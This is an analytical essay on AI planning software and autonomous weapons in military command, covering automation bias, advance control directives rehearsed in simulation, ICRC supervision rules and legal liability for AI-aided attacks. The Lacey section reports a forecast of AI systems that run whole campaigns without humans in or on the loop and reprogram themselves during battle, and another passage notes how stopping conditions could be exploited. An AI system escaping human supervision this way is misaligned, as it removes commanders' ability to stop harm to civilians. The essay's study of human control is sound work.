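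There is less evidence on senior officers, and it concerns what they say they would trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate imaginary AI systems used in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted systems more when people kept some control, when international rules applied, and when the purpose was intelligence collection rather than strikes. An officer with these preferences may still accept a system's top-ranked plan without checking it when tired.

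People's accounts of their own decisions are weak evidence of how much a recommendation influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, many participants doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly, but people who have anchored on a suggestion seldom notice that they have.

The results differ partly because the tasks were different. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, and the Australians could see the stranger for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and most of them deferred to the machine. Choosing a course of action is in some respects closer to Holbrook's task, because the colonel can't look at a screen and see whether the smoke in the south will fool the enemy. But the colonel has hours instead of seconds, and a staff to argue with. None of these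 experiments tested officers choosing between whole plans.

### Smaller headquarters

Armies want to know how many officers a headquarters needs when software writes the estimates and plans. The War on the Rocks commentary argues for smaller, more expert staffs. It would make the largest cuts among people who collect data and assemble briefings, and the smallest among those with the experience to challenge the software's results. It also proposes a trial in one headquarters before any wider change.

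The commentary acknowledges that a small staff may trust polished work it can't easily check, and may forget how to plan without the network. Extra staff also help a headquarters keep working after it loses a section chief. An enemy could exploit a small staff by using decoys to fool its software. According to the commentary, Chinese procurement documents describe AI partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in the officer corps, which would make Chinese headquarters attractive targets for such deception.

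The harder problem is producing officers experienced enough to catch bad recommendations. A major who can spot a bad bridging estimate today probably spent years as a captain writing them. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop judgement by repeatedly deciding for themselves, and that constant reliance on AI deprives them of that practice. If this is right, an army could cut its junior planners and notice no loss for ten years, because officers who had learned the old way would still be serving.

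That argument is plausible but so far rests mostly on theory. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also write that people in high-stakes operations accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. Holbrook's civilians come close to that range, but the West Point cadets are far below it. Junior officers might also learn faster with software that let them try 50 plans in a good simulation and see how each one failed, if somebody made them explain the failures.

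A trial headquarters could test both views. Half of its planners could write their own estimates before seeing the software's, while the other half only reviewed the software's. After a year, both groups would plan an operation with the network off, and judges would score the plans without knowing which group had written each one.

### Can mission command be automated?

Wilcox and Metcalf object to cuts in staff, and they also write that mission command "is not subject to automation". They argue that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops and an intuitive sense of what those troops can do, and that software can replicate neither. They also raise cases in which a subordinate's initiative changes the goal of the whole operation or needs reserves that a neighbouring unit was counting on.

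Mission command is a relationship between people who trust one another and answer for what they do, so almost by definition a program can't take a person's place in it. Software can still calculate crossing times or write a good plan for the commander to adopt. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI may help with the "science of control". Some of their technical objections, such as language models' poor arithmetic and geography, matter less for an agent with a calculator and a map database, and they note that the technology has already advanced.

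The argument is stronger when it is about understanding the plan. If the colonel chose Upstream because it had the top score, the statement of intent may contain little more than "cross in the north". A battalion commander who finds the northern road blocked needs to know that the aim was to reach the road bridge before the enemy reserve. Somebody at headquarters must understand the plan well enough to explain that. Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to "own" a plan because the officers, not the machine, will brief it.

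Software could also weaken mission command. A human staff leaves the method to the battalions partly because it has no time to write out every company's route. Software can write out those routes in seconds, and a nervous commander might include them all in the orders.

### Think first, then consult the machine

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to work on a problem before putting it to an AI. Holbrook and colleagues likewise suggest giving users time to deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust.

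But answering first is not enough to keep people from deferring to a machine. All of Holbrook's participants answered before the robot spoke, and most still changed their minds when it disagreed. The War College team also began without Donovan. A written plan with reasons should be harder to abandon than a guess about an image that is no longer visible, though nobody seems to have tested this with military planners.

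Even if the method doesn't stop people from deferring to the software, it gives them an option the software did not choose. At the DASH-2 pace, a staff could write one plan of its own and check five of the software's in about the time it used to spend writing three. A commander could then ask why the staff's plan differs from the software's, which is often more useful than asking which plan scored higher.

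### Show the uncertainty

Cadets in the aircraft test changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The comparable civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-judged trust. Relying more on tested advisers is a good habit, but it did not help in this experiment because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. In a headquarters, too, a confidence label is useful only if someone has measured how often plans with that label work.

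General warnings do not seem to help much. People followed Holbrook's robot despite its warning that it could be wrong, while a similar warning may have led the Australian trainees to ignore correct labels. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

A specific warning gives an officer something to check, whereas a figure such as "87% confidence" conveys very little. A colonel who reads "This plan fails if the bridge takes more than four and a half hours" can ask the engineers whether it might take that long.

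### Plant errors in training

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to "break" models in training so that they see the models' limits for themselves. An instructor could go further and hide mistakes in the software's plans. This exercise becomes more useful as software improves. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. An officer who reviews ten plans a day from a tool that is right 97% of the time will see a bad one about every three days, and will probably stop checking for errors.

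Instructors can also use planted errors to measure how well officers check plans, which is the unknown in the time budget. If an officer finds 14 of 20 errors, the detection rate is about 70%, give or take ten points. The errors have to resemble real ones, such as the wrong sensor for the weather, because practice at spotting obvious ones, such as tanks in a lake, won't help. Instructors should also include plenty of sound plans and count how many the officer wrongly rejects, or the training may replace automation bias with undue distrust of the machine.

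### Practise without the tools

Wilcox and Metcalf say that when AI begins to erode a staff's grasp of its own plan, the staff should stop and work without it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also want headquarters to keep a way of working without computers, to record the commander's reasoning, and to assign people to contest it. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) proposes planning exercises with simulations and compulsory pauses for reflection.

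Switching off the software may not restore officers' independent judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after it was taken away, and extended them to ambiguous cases. If planning software has always allowed three hours for a floating bridge, staff who learned from it may use the same figure when they plan on a paper map. Officers should therefore learn to plan before they learn to use the software, and they need an instructor who can point out their mistakes when they practise without it.

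## Approving machine action in advance through simulation

Some systems act too quickly for people to write a plan before consulting the software or to check its output carefully. Software that returns artillery fire within seconds will have acted before an officer has read the alert. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that, before deployment, people study the system in simulation, decide what it may do, and record the decision in an advance control directive that a commander signs.

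Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, leaves it to lawyers to turn the idea into a legal instrument. Her main subject is autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has switched them on. The directive would govern any period after activation in which nobody intervenes. Devitt argues that if a state considers using such a weapon justified in a given case, it should have to write down the justification and the limits. She does not argue for using any particular weapon. The same kind of document would suit less controversial machines, such as robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

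### Changing the speed of events

Defences against missiles and cyberattacks act too fast for anyone to follow. Drilling can speed up soldiers' reactions, but Devitt argues that it does not speed up careful reasoning in the same way. She would therefore slow the simulation down. Suppose the software that protects the brigade's floating bridge takes 20 seconds from an enemy gun's first shot to the order to fire back. At one-sixtieth speed, the simulation of this sequence takes 20 minutes, long enough for the colonel, a gunner and a lawyer to stop at each step and ask what the radar has measured and how likely it is to be wrong.

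A vessel that monitors the deep ocean for weeks causes the opposite problem, because people stop paying attention. Devitt would speed up the simulation for such missions. At sixty times normal speed, a 30-day patrol takes 12 hours, and cutting the uneventful stretches shortens it further. She suggests that real patrols could report in the same condensed way. She describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance boat that sails itself until it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. A remote operator then takes over. Most research on bored operators has focused on changing their screens or dividing the work differently, rather than on changing the tempo.

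Large numbers of machines are harder to deal with, because each drone in a swarm may act slowly enough for a person to follow, but nobody can follow all of them. Devitt wants experts to break the swarm's decisions into parts, run the swarm at full speed through many different risks, and show people the analysed results. If 200 drones each make one decision a minute for two hours, they make 24,000 decisions. If one in a thousand is bad, about 24 are bad, and a random sample of 100 would include any of them only about one time in ten. The analysis therefore has to pick out the cases most likely to go wrong, and its designers largely determine what the commander learns.

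The drones' mistakes may not be independent, either. Nichols (2026) points out in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that AI agents running the same model can all fail together, whereas one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others. A flaw that the rehearsal missed could appear in all 200 drones on the same night.

### The medical model

Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where an advance care directive records which treatments patients want if they later become too ill to decide. These directives emerged in the 1970s to let patients refuse unwanted treatments, such as tube feeding, near the end of life. The form matters less than the planning behind it, which should include repeated conversations with doctors about the patient's values and the likely results of each treatment. A directive carries more legal weight when those conversations took place, and misleading information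 can undermine it.

Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. A commander has not freely authorised an action if they received only some of the facts, chosen to suit somebody's agenda, or if they treated approval as a formality.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging. Directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia and elderly New Yorkers during the Covid-19 pandemic, but she cites a two-page 2020 article by Morrison for a "wealth of evidence" that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and a conversation held years earlier can't cover every combination of disease and treatment. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to the few functions they can plan for, and that the machine's side of the agreement won't change.

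This second point can also be a weakness. In a hospital, a relative or doctor reads the directive and may notice that the patient had a different situation in mind. When an autonomous weapon acts alone, nobody makes that check, so the weapon will carry out the directive even when it no longer fits the situation.

### Turning up the fog

People can't take responsibility for a system if they have seen it work only with perfect information. To show that simulators can already model imperfect information, Devitt describes work by Tryhorn and colleagues on AFSIM, a framework for military simulations. Their add-on, the Fog Analysis Tool, lets an analyst degrade each sensor and radio link in a scenario. The analyst can add errors to a radar's bearings, require more radar returns before it starts tracking an object, or delay and corrupt messages. Simulated subordinates who receive late or wrong data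 then carry out orders that may not match the commander's intent. The tool still needed development before anyone could validate it, and Devitt offers it only as an indication of what is possible.

At the river, the colonel could use such a tool to test different reporting delays. Suppose the software orders fire once every ten minutes on average, and observers see families entering the area. If their report takes one minute, there is about a 10% chance that the software will order fire before it arrives. If the report takes 20 minutes, the software will order fire twice on average. The colonel may not be able to prevent the delay, but can tell the software to stop when reports are late.

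### A directive for the river

Before any rehearsal, the colonel intended to let the software return fire until noon. After the rehearsals, the directive might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Software, two radars and one artillery battery, in exactly the version that the brigade rehearsed |
| Purpose | Keep the floating bridge usable until the brigade holds the road bridge |
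| Permitted actions | Order fire at an enemy gun that both radars locate while it is shooting |
| Prohibited actions | Fire at people or vehicles, at guns that have stopped shooting, or within 500 metres of a house |
| Area | The marked area beyond the far bank, without the northern road |
| Duration | Ten at night to six in the morning, or until the brigade holds the road bridge, if that is sooner |
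| Stopping conditions | 40 engagements; two minutes without contact with headquarters; observers' reports more than two minutes late; civilians or friendly troops in the area |
| Supervision | An artillery officer watches throughout and can stop the system at any time |
| Rehearsal | Before the war: 300 engagements, some with jamming, false radar echoes and late reports. Today: six engagements on a map of the river, at one-sixtieth speed |
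| Signatures | The artillery battalion's commander, who prepared the directive, and the colonel, who approves its use. The legal adviser attaches an opinion |
| Records | Every radar track, fire order and stop, for review afterwards |

The rehearsals have changed the end time, because the simulated residents began leaving their cellars at first light. They also led to the rule about late reports. The six slow engagements take two hours, which is probably as much as the colonel can spare before ten at night, so most rehearsing has to happen in peacetime. Devitt expects the first directive for any system to take a lot of work, and later ones to draw on a library of earlier work. A library would make the method practical, but it would also make it easy to reissue the previous directive with only the date changed.

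Devitt's own list of contents is broader and includes the system's weaknesses, the weather and terrain it can handle, the commander's attitude to risk, the recovery of damaged equipment, and a division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander. It has no separate entry for stopping conditions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, from which Devitt takes her definition, comes closer to having one. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the directive extends human judgment beyond the design stage when a weapon can't complete its engagements as the operator intended. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of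 command", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

### Who writes it

Devitt proposes that the officer who prepares and signs a directive should know the system intimately. Higher commanders would need a good summary and would accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the system. A team of experts, including lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists, would help write the directive.

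Devitt compares her proposal with the controls that Australia described in 2019, which cover a weapon's whole life: design, testing and legal review, strategic guidance, the decision to deploy and the decision to use it. Reviews after use can cover any of these stages. Australia has not adopted advance control directives, but the comparison shows how many choices other people have made before a commander receives the weapon. Devitt wants commanders to take part while engineers are still designing the screens and safeguards, when they are easiest to change.

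The officer who writes directives well may differ from the traditional commander. Clausewitz wanted commanders to have courage in danger and presence of mind. Devitt thinks an "autonomy commander" needs patience for long hours of simulation, attention to detail and skill with probabilities. Orders to a machine need to be more explicit than orders to a human subordinate, and they must address inaction. For example, they may need to specify whether an autonomous vessel on a secret mission should reveal itself to help a boat in distress.

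If command judgement comes from practice, as Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue, a separate career path is risky. An officer who has never commanded in real time may not think of the events that most need a rule. Devitt partly allows for this by listing operational experience as a required skill, and she leaves open whether the same officer should later command in the field.

### Consent and rules of engagement

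Unlike a patient signing a directive, who decides about her own body, the colonel decides what may happen to the residents, the enemy's gunners and the brigade's own soldiers, none of whom have agreed to it. Devitt discusses only a narrower version of this problem, that commanders in no physical danger may take the decision less seriously. She answers that they still risk legal consequences and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. These risks may make commanders more careful, but they don't resolve the lack of consent from the people affected.

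Rules of engagement are a better comparison, and Devitt expects directives to connect with them. Governments already decide in advance when soldiers may fire, without asking the people at risk. Nichols, a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, notes that ordinary military orders also set escalation thresholds and conditions for calling off a mission. The lack of consent is therefore a moral problem with war in general, and directives don't make it worse.

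The comparison is limited because a soldier applying the rules can see that the figure by the gun is a child and hold fire, even if the rules permit a shot. The soldier also answers for that choice. Nichols argues that when a commander delegates tasks to AI agents, answerability stays with the commander. The directive at least records who that commander is.

The medical model does suggest one improvement. The brigade could assign one officer to speak for the residents during the rehearsals, with the right to enter an objection in the directive.

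### When events leave the rehearsed range

Detailed plans can fail badly in war. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. She concludes that commanders and autonomous systems both need to be agile. But the more freely a system adapts, the less of its behaviour the person who signed its directive has approved in advance.

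In Devitt's scheme, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, but it may not detect that a situation is new. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports a truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard wheels, and she concedes that it may be impossible to build an AI system that always detects when it is unreliable. Simple limits are safer because they do not depend on the system interpreting the battle correctly. For example, the software at the river stops at six even if it has been misinterpreting its sensor data since midnight.

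The rehearsals can't rule out rare errors even within the expected range. If the software broke its limits in 1% of engagements, it would still get through 300 rehearsals without a mistake about one time in twenty. With the same 1% error rate, 40 real engagements would include at least one mistake about a third of the time. This calculation assumes that the simulator is accurate.

Each stopping condition gives the enemy a way to switch the system off, in this case by jamming the radio for two minutes. An enemy that worked out the 500-metre rule could move its guns next to houses, which would protect the guns and endanger the residents. The brigade therefore has to keep the limits secret and decide, for each one, whether an unnecessary stop is worse than an unwanted shot. An unnecessary stop is tolerable at the river because officers can direct the battery themselves, though more slowly, but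 on a ship under missile attack it might lead to the loss of the ship.

### Supervision and deactivation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, objects to relying on advance approval alone. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military, or if the expected harm to civilians becomes excessive. Because this duty continues during the attack, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions. It calls for effective supervision and timely deactivation, for limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

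Much of this is compatible with Devitt's proposal. The ICRC also expects commanders to assess, before activating a weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, though it thinks they can do so only under strict limits. Rehearsal is a sensible way to make that assessment, and the directive is a natural place to record it.

ICRC (2019) and the 2026 paper disagree about weapons that nobody can supervise. ICRC (2019) called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements". The 2026 paper is slightly more flexible, because it allows weapons without a human override if they reliably destroy or disable themselves. This leaves some room for a directive in a system that is out of contact. But a timer cannot stop an attack in response to a bus full of civilians arriving, which is the kind of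 change the law is meant to address.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter view that earlier human input "cannot substitute" for control during use. It suggests that autonomous systems may need to operate at human speed. That would slow down the weapon itself, whereas Devitt slows down the simulation to give people time to think. Slowing the weapon is safer when the user can accept the delay, but it would not help against an incoming missile.

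The colonel does not have to choose between a directive and supervision, because headquarters is in contact with its own battery. The ICRC would probably still object to the draft. It accepts targets such as enemy guns, but it wants these weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian buildings, and 500 metres from a house may not meet that condition. It also argues that the law may require the commander to use another feasible method if that method would let a person step in and reduce the harm to civilians.

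### Commander's intent as the last human order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, would extend advance approval from one system to a whole campaign. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will control the decisive opening battles of wars after 2030, and that any force that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. He bases this mainly on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, but thinks AI specialised for war would be enough.

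In Lacey's scenario, people still decide whether to start a war, although defences may respond to an attack without waiting for a human decision. AI agents then pursue the commander's intent at every level. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 on the first, one agent reassigns the remaining drones. If losses in the Taiwan Strait are too heavy, a higher-level agent may abandon operations there. The intent therefore has to contain the context for every such decision. Teams of officers and AI would build it over thousands of simulations and keep updating it until war began. It would be the only order the commander gave the system. Officers would need to understand war better than before, because they would have no chance to learn during the battle.

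Lacey's argument about speed is persuasive against requiring a person to approve each action. It is weaker against an off switch, which causes no delay until somebody uses it, although the enemy may jam the link. Speed may also matter less to the outcome than he assumes. Lacey says AI made the pace of the American strikes on Iran possible, but Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that AI-aided air power failed in that war. Lacey accepts that the loser of the opening battle may fight on, and that soldiers would then have to take the ground.

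A bigger problem is that the document would be too long and change too often for a commander to read in full. The U.S. Army wants a commander's intent to fit in a paragraph, but Lacey expects tens of thousands of pages. At two minutes a page, reading 30,000 pages would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The commander would have to trust summaries, many of them presumably written by AI, so the signature would mean little by Devitt's standard of informed approval.

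The pages of instructions would also have to state every moral limit. Lacey writes that past war plans could leave these out because human commanders were trusted to supply them, whereas the machine will pursue its instructions "ruthlessly". The artillery software at the river does one job, so its prohibitions fit in one line of a table, but a system that runs a campaign could do harm that nobody on the staff had thought to forbid.

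Lacey also expects the AI to reprogram itself as it fights, and perhaps to be ten times better by the end of the first day. The commander would then have rehearsed with a different system from the one fighting. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate, and therefore illegal, if its behaviour changes unpredictably after activation. A commander could freeze the software and approve only a few hours of action at a time, rehearsing and signing again before each extension. Lacey would presumably answer that a force that stopped to do this would lose.

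## Legal responsibility for a decision made with AI

A commander's signature on a plan shows who approved it but doesn't make it lawful. If carrying out the plan kills civilians because of a software error, a court has to decide what the commander's duties were, whether anyone breached them and whether the breach was a crime. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) found no prosecution yet for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so lawyers still argue from older cases.

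### Duties in planning an attack

The main duties come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Most of them fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the colonel and the planning staff but not their software. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC lists these duties as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only to commanders above a given level. A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable rejected that limit and said the duty falls on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take precautions (IIHL, 2021).

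| Duty | What a simulation can add | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care in all military operations | Show where troops and fleeing residents would meet | Find out where the residents are |
| Verify that the target is military | Show which doubtful fact matters most | Establish the fact |
| Choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm | Compare weapons, routes and timings | Think of the options and judge which are feasible |
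| Refrain if the expected harm is excessive | Estimate the range of harm | Decide whether it is excessive |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | List warning signs | Watch for them and stop the attack |
| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | Estimate how many could leave in time | Give the warning |

The duty of constant care is the broadest. Quéguiner (2006) points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that it covers troop movements before any fighting, whereas the more detailed duties apply only to attacks. If the brigade's planning software fills the northern road with armoured vehicles while families are leaving by it, the brigade could breach this duty before anybody fires.

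A simulation cannot verify a target, because it starts from a list of targets somebody has already identified. If somebody has listed a shelter as a command post, every run repeats the mistake. Quéguiner, an ICRC lawyer, writes that the law does not require certainty, but that attackers in doubt must seek more information and may not bomb on suspicion alone. They need not own sophisticated equipment, but they must use the most effective means reasonably available to them. A brigade that has a good simulator may therefore have to use it, and its commander would need a reason for ignoring it.

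Simulation is most useful for choosing methods. In the river simulation, Helicopter succeeded more often than Upstream but destroyed three times as many houses. The colonel isn't obliged to choose Upstream, but should be able to explain a decision to choose Helicopter.

A program cannot determine whether civilian harm is excessive by applying a fixed limit. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, has said that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions and definitely not on others. Software that used 15 expected civilian deaths as its cutoff would approve some unlawful attacks and reject some lawful ones.

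### What harm was "expected"?

Suppose the software locates the enemy battalion's command post in a house at the edge of the river town and recommends shelling it. The staff simulates the attack 1,000 times. It kills 2 civilians in each of 950 runs and 42 in each of the other 50. The mean is (950 × 2 + 50 × 42) ÷ 1,000 = 4 civilian deaths, although no run produces exactly 4.

Article 57 forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) takes expected harm to be harm that was reasonably foreseeable. This differs from an expected value in statistics, which is a mean. After 50 simulation runs with 42 deaths, the colonel could hardly call such a result unforeseeable.

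It is less clear how much weight a 5% chance of 42 deaths should have. Suppose a reasonable commander would accept 10 civilian deaths to destroy this command post, but not 42. The attack is then lawful if the colonel may rely on the most common result or the mean, and unlawful if every foreseeable result must be acceptable. The most common result is a poor guide, since it would still be 2 deaths if the chance of 42 were 49%. But requiring every foreseeable result to be acceptable would rule out almost any attack near a town, because a shell can always go astray.

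Lawyers often ask whether a fact is "certain enough" to count. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) questions the habit of applying one fixed threshold. If the paper is right, there is no set probability at which the 42 deaths begin to matter, and the colonel has to consider both how bad the result would be and how likely it is. The mean of 4 deaths combines the two, but an attack certain to kill four people would have the same mean.

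A reasonable commander would ask what the 50 bad runs have in common. In this example, each of those runs has 40 residents sheltering in the cellar next door. They are there in 5% of the runs because somebody entered that figure, so the colonel should ask where it came from.

The staff can also use the bad runs to decide what to check. Suppose a drone watching the house for an hour would detect people in the cellar 80% of the time if they were there, and would never report people who were not. If it detects people, the colonel can warn them, wait or choose a smaller weapon. If it detects nobody, the chance that the cellar is occupied falls from 5% to about 1%, and the mean number of deaths falls to about 2.4.

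Whether the attack is lawful can depend on this check. An expert report by the ICRC says that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. Even if a mean of 4 deaths is not excessive, the colonel may break the law by attacking without the drone when the brigade could have spared it for an hour.

Some bad results have a cause that nobody can check in time, such as a faulty fuse, and the colonel then has to weigh the risk as it stands. The colonel must scrutinize the military advantage in the same way, and cannot weigh average deaths against the full value of destroying the command post if it has moved away in a third of the runs. A force that made 20 attacks like this one would have a 64% chance of killing 42 people at least once, although the rule applies to each attack separately.

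### What the stored runs would prove

Wright, a former legal adviser to an American general in Iraq, discusses a "subjective-objective" standard for excessive harm. Broadly, under such a standard, the commander's decision is judged by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from what the commander knew at the time. The stored runs would be strong evidence of what the headquarters knew. They would show that 42 deaths had appeared in the results beforehand, which inputs produced that figure, and which safer options the staff had tested.

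The runs would not prove that the real chance was 5%. If the screen showed only the mean, they would not prove that the colonel knew about the bad results either, so a headquarters should also store what was on the screen. The legal test concerns what the attacker expected beforehand, so the deaths themselves would not make the attack unlawful, and an attack that kills nobody can still be unlawful.

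The same records could help defend a colonel who saw the 50 bad runs, sent the drone and attacked after it found nobody, or help prosecute one who saw them and did nothing about them. A staff worried about this might run 20 simulations instead of 1,000, which would give it a 36% chance of seeing no bad results. Not having seen one would be a poor defence if the staff had time to run all 1,000.

Investigators may also need to repeat the runs. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) warn in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system behaved if it has changed since the attack. To prevent this, an army has to keep the exact version of the software it used, along with the inputs and random numbers from the runs.

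### Direct commission

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Under Article 30, people know of a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, ICC appeals judges read this phrase as requiring virtual certainty in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga.

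The war crime of launching a disproportionate attack is also narrower than Article 57, because the attacker must know that the attack will cause clearly excessive harm. A colonel who shelled the house without checking the cellar may have breached Article 57 but would almost certainly not be guilty at the ICC, given a 5% chance of 42 deaths. Heller (2023) notes that customary law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A court that applied this standard could give the 50 runs much more weight.

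Suppose the software was wrong, and the house contained displaced families and no command post. The colonel would plead a mistake of fact. According to Heller, an honest mistake rules out guilt even if it was grossly negligent. Scharf and Bazzy ask instead whether relying on the software was reasonable. Heller's view fits the Rome Statute better, because Article 32 excuses a mistake that removes the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. Unfortunately, this means an officer who never checks may be safer from this charge than one who checks, has doubts and attacks anyway.

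A known error rate complicates the defence. If the colonel knows that 10% of the software's identifications are wrong and approves 100 targets, it is virtually certain that some are mistakes, but not that any particular one is. No court seems to have decided whether being certain of some mistakes amounts to knowledge. Heller thinks an operator who kept using a weapon after it had behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance, especially if that behaviour had violated the law of war.

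Heller also argues that when more people are involved, it can be easier to find one who knew about a weapon's flaw. An officer might not know that a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, while its programmer does. Heller thinks a court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. A conviction would be difficult at the ICC, where a helper must act for the purpose of facilitating a crime. Aiding also normally requires someone else to have committed the crime, and in this example the officer has not.

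### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to meet than the intent and knowledge required by Article 30. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, such as managers at a software company, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

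However, Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The colonel can be liable if an analyst reports the house as a command post, knowing it is a shelter, and the colonel had ignored warnings about that analyst. If the analyst honestly believed the software, there is no crime and the colonel is not liable under this article. Heller points out that the result would be the same if a human scout had made the mistake.

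Prosecutors do not always have to identify the guilty subordinate. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need only show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. This would help prosecutors if a dozen analysts had handled the same target. Heller therefore expects autonomous weapons to create a new gap in command responsibility only when prosecutors cannot identify the culprit and the culprit's group is outside any military or civilian chain of command.

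### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, generally without proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind. Quéguiner stresses that the duties to take precautions are binding and that a breach makes the state internationally responsible. He also places responsibility at every link in the chain, holding intelligence services responsible for unreliable information and decision-makers responsible if they misuse reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. These people remain in the chain, with the same responsibilities, when software is added to it.

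State responsibility is the only route that clearly covers honest carelessness:

| Why the brigade shelled the shelter | Colonel as direct perpetrator | Colonel under command responsibility | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colonel knew what it was | Liable | Unnecessary | Responsible |
| An analyst knew, and the colonel should have known about the analyst | Not liable | Liable, if the colonel failed to act | Responsible |
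| Everyone believed the software, but nobody made a feasible check | Probably not liable at the ICC | Not liable | Responsible |
| Everyone made every feasible check and still believed the software | Not liable | Not liable | Not responsible |

National military law, such as the American law against negligent dereliction of duty, can deal with some of the third case. In the fourth case, the victims' families have no claim under the law of war, though some armies make voluntary payments. Even where a state is clearly responsible, families may struggle to enforce a claim, because international courts usually need the state's consent and national courts are often reluctant to judge military operations.

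### Legal review of planning software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Scharf and Bazzy write that the Geneva Conventions do not class digital tools as weapons, but that systems which help select targets, such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender, still need review. The two claims are consistent if the software is a means or method of warfare. They add that Israel has not ratified the protocol and that no customary rule obliges it to conduct these reviews.

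A sensible rule is to review any software in which a fault could change whom or what a force attacks. A fuel calculator would seldom need review, but a program that ranks weapons or writes courses of action would. Asking whether planning software could ever be used unlawfully is less helpful, because even a paper map can be used to plan an unlawful attack. The review should instead set conditions of use. For example, it could require the software to display results that are rare but involve many civilian deaths, or forbid its use in towns until someone has measured its error rate there.

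Frequent updates are a practical problem, because reviewers may learn little about a new version from a review of the previous one. Heller (2025) insists in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that states must not leave the review to companies with a financial interest in the result. Bo cites Paola Gaeta's argument that the individuals responsible for the review could be criminally liable for a serious failure to carry it out.

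### Software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy, of Case Western Reserve University's law school, want courts to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to ensure that engineers had designed and tested the system properly, then monitor it and intervene when it went wrong. Article 28's negligence standard would apply if the commander should have known that the system would lead to unlawful attacks. Only people would be punished. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because they influence what the system does.

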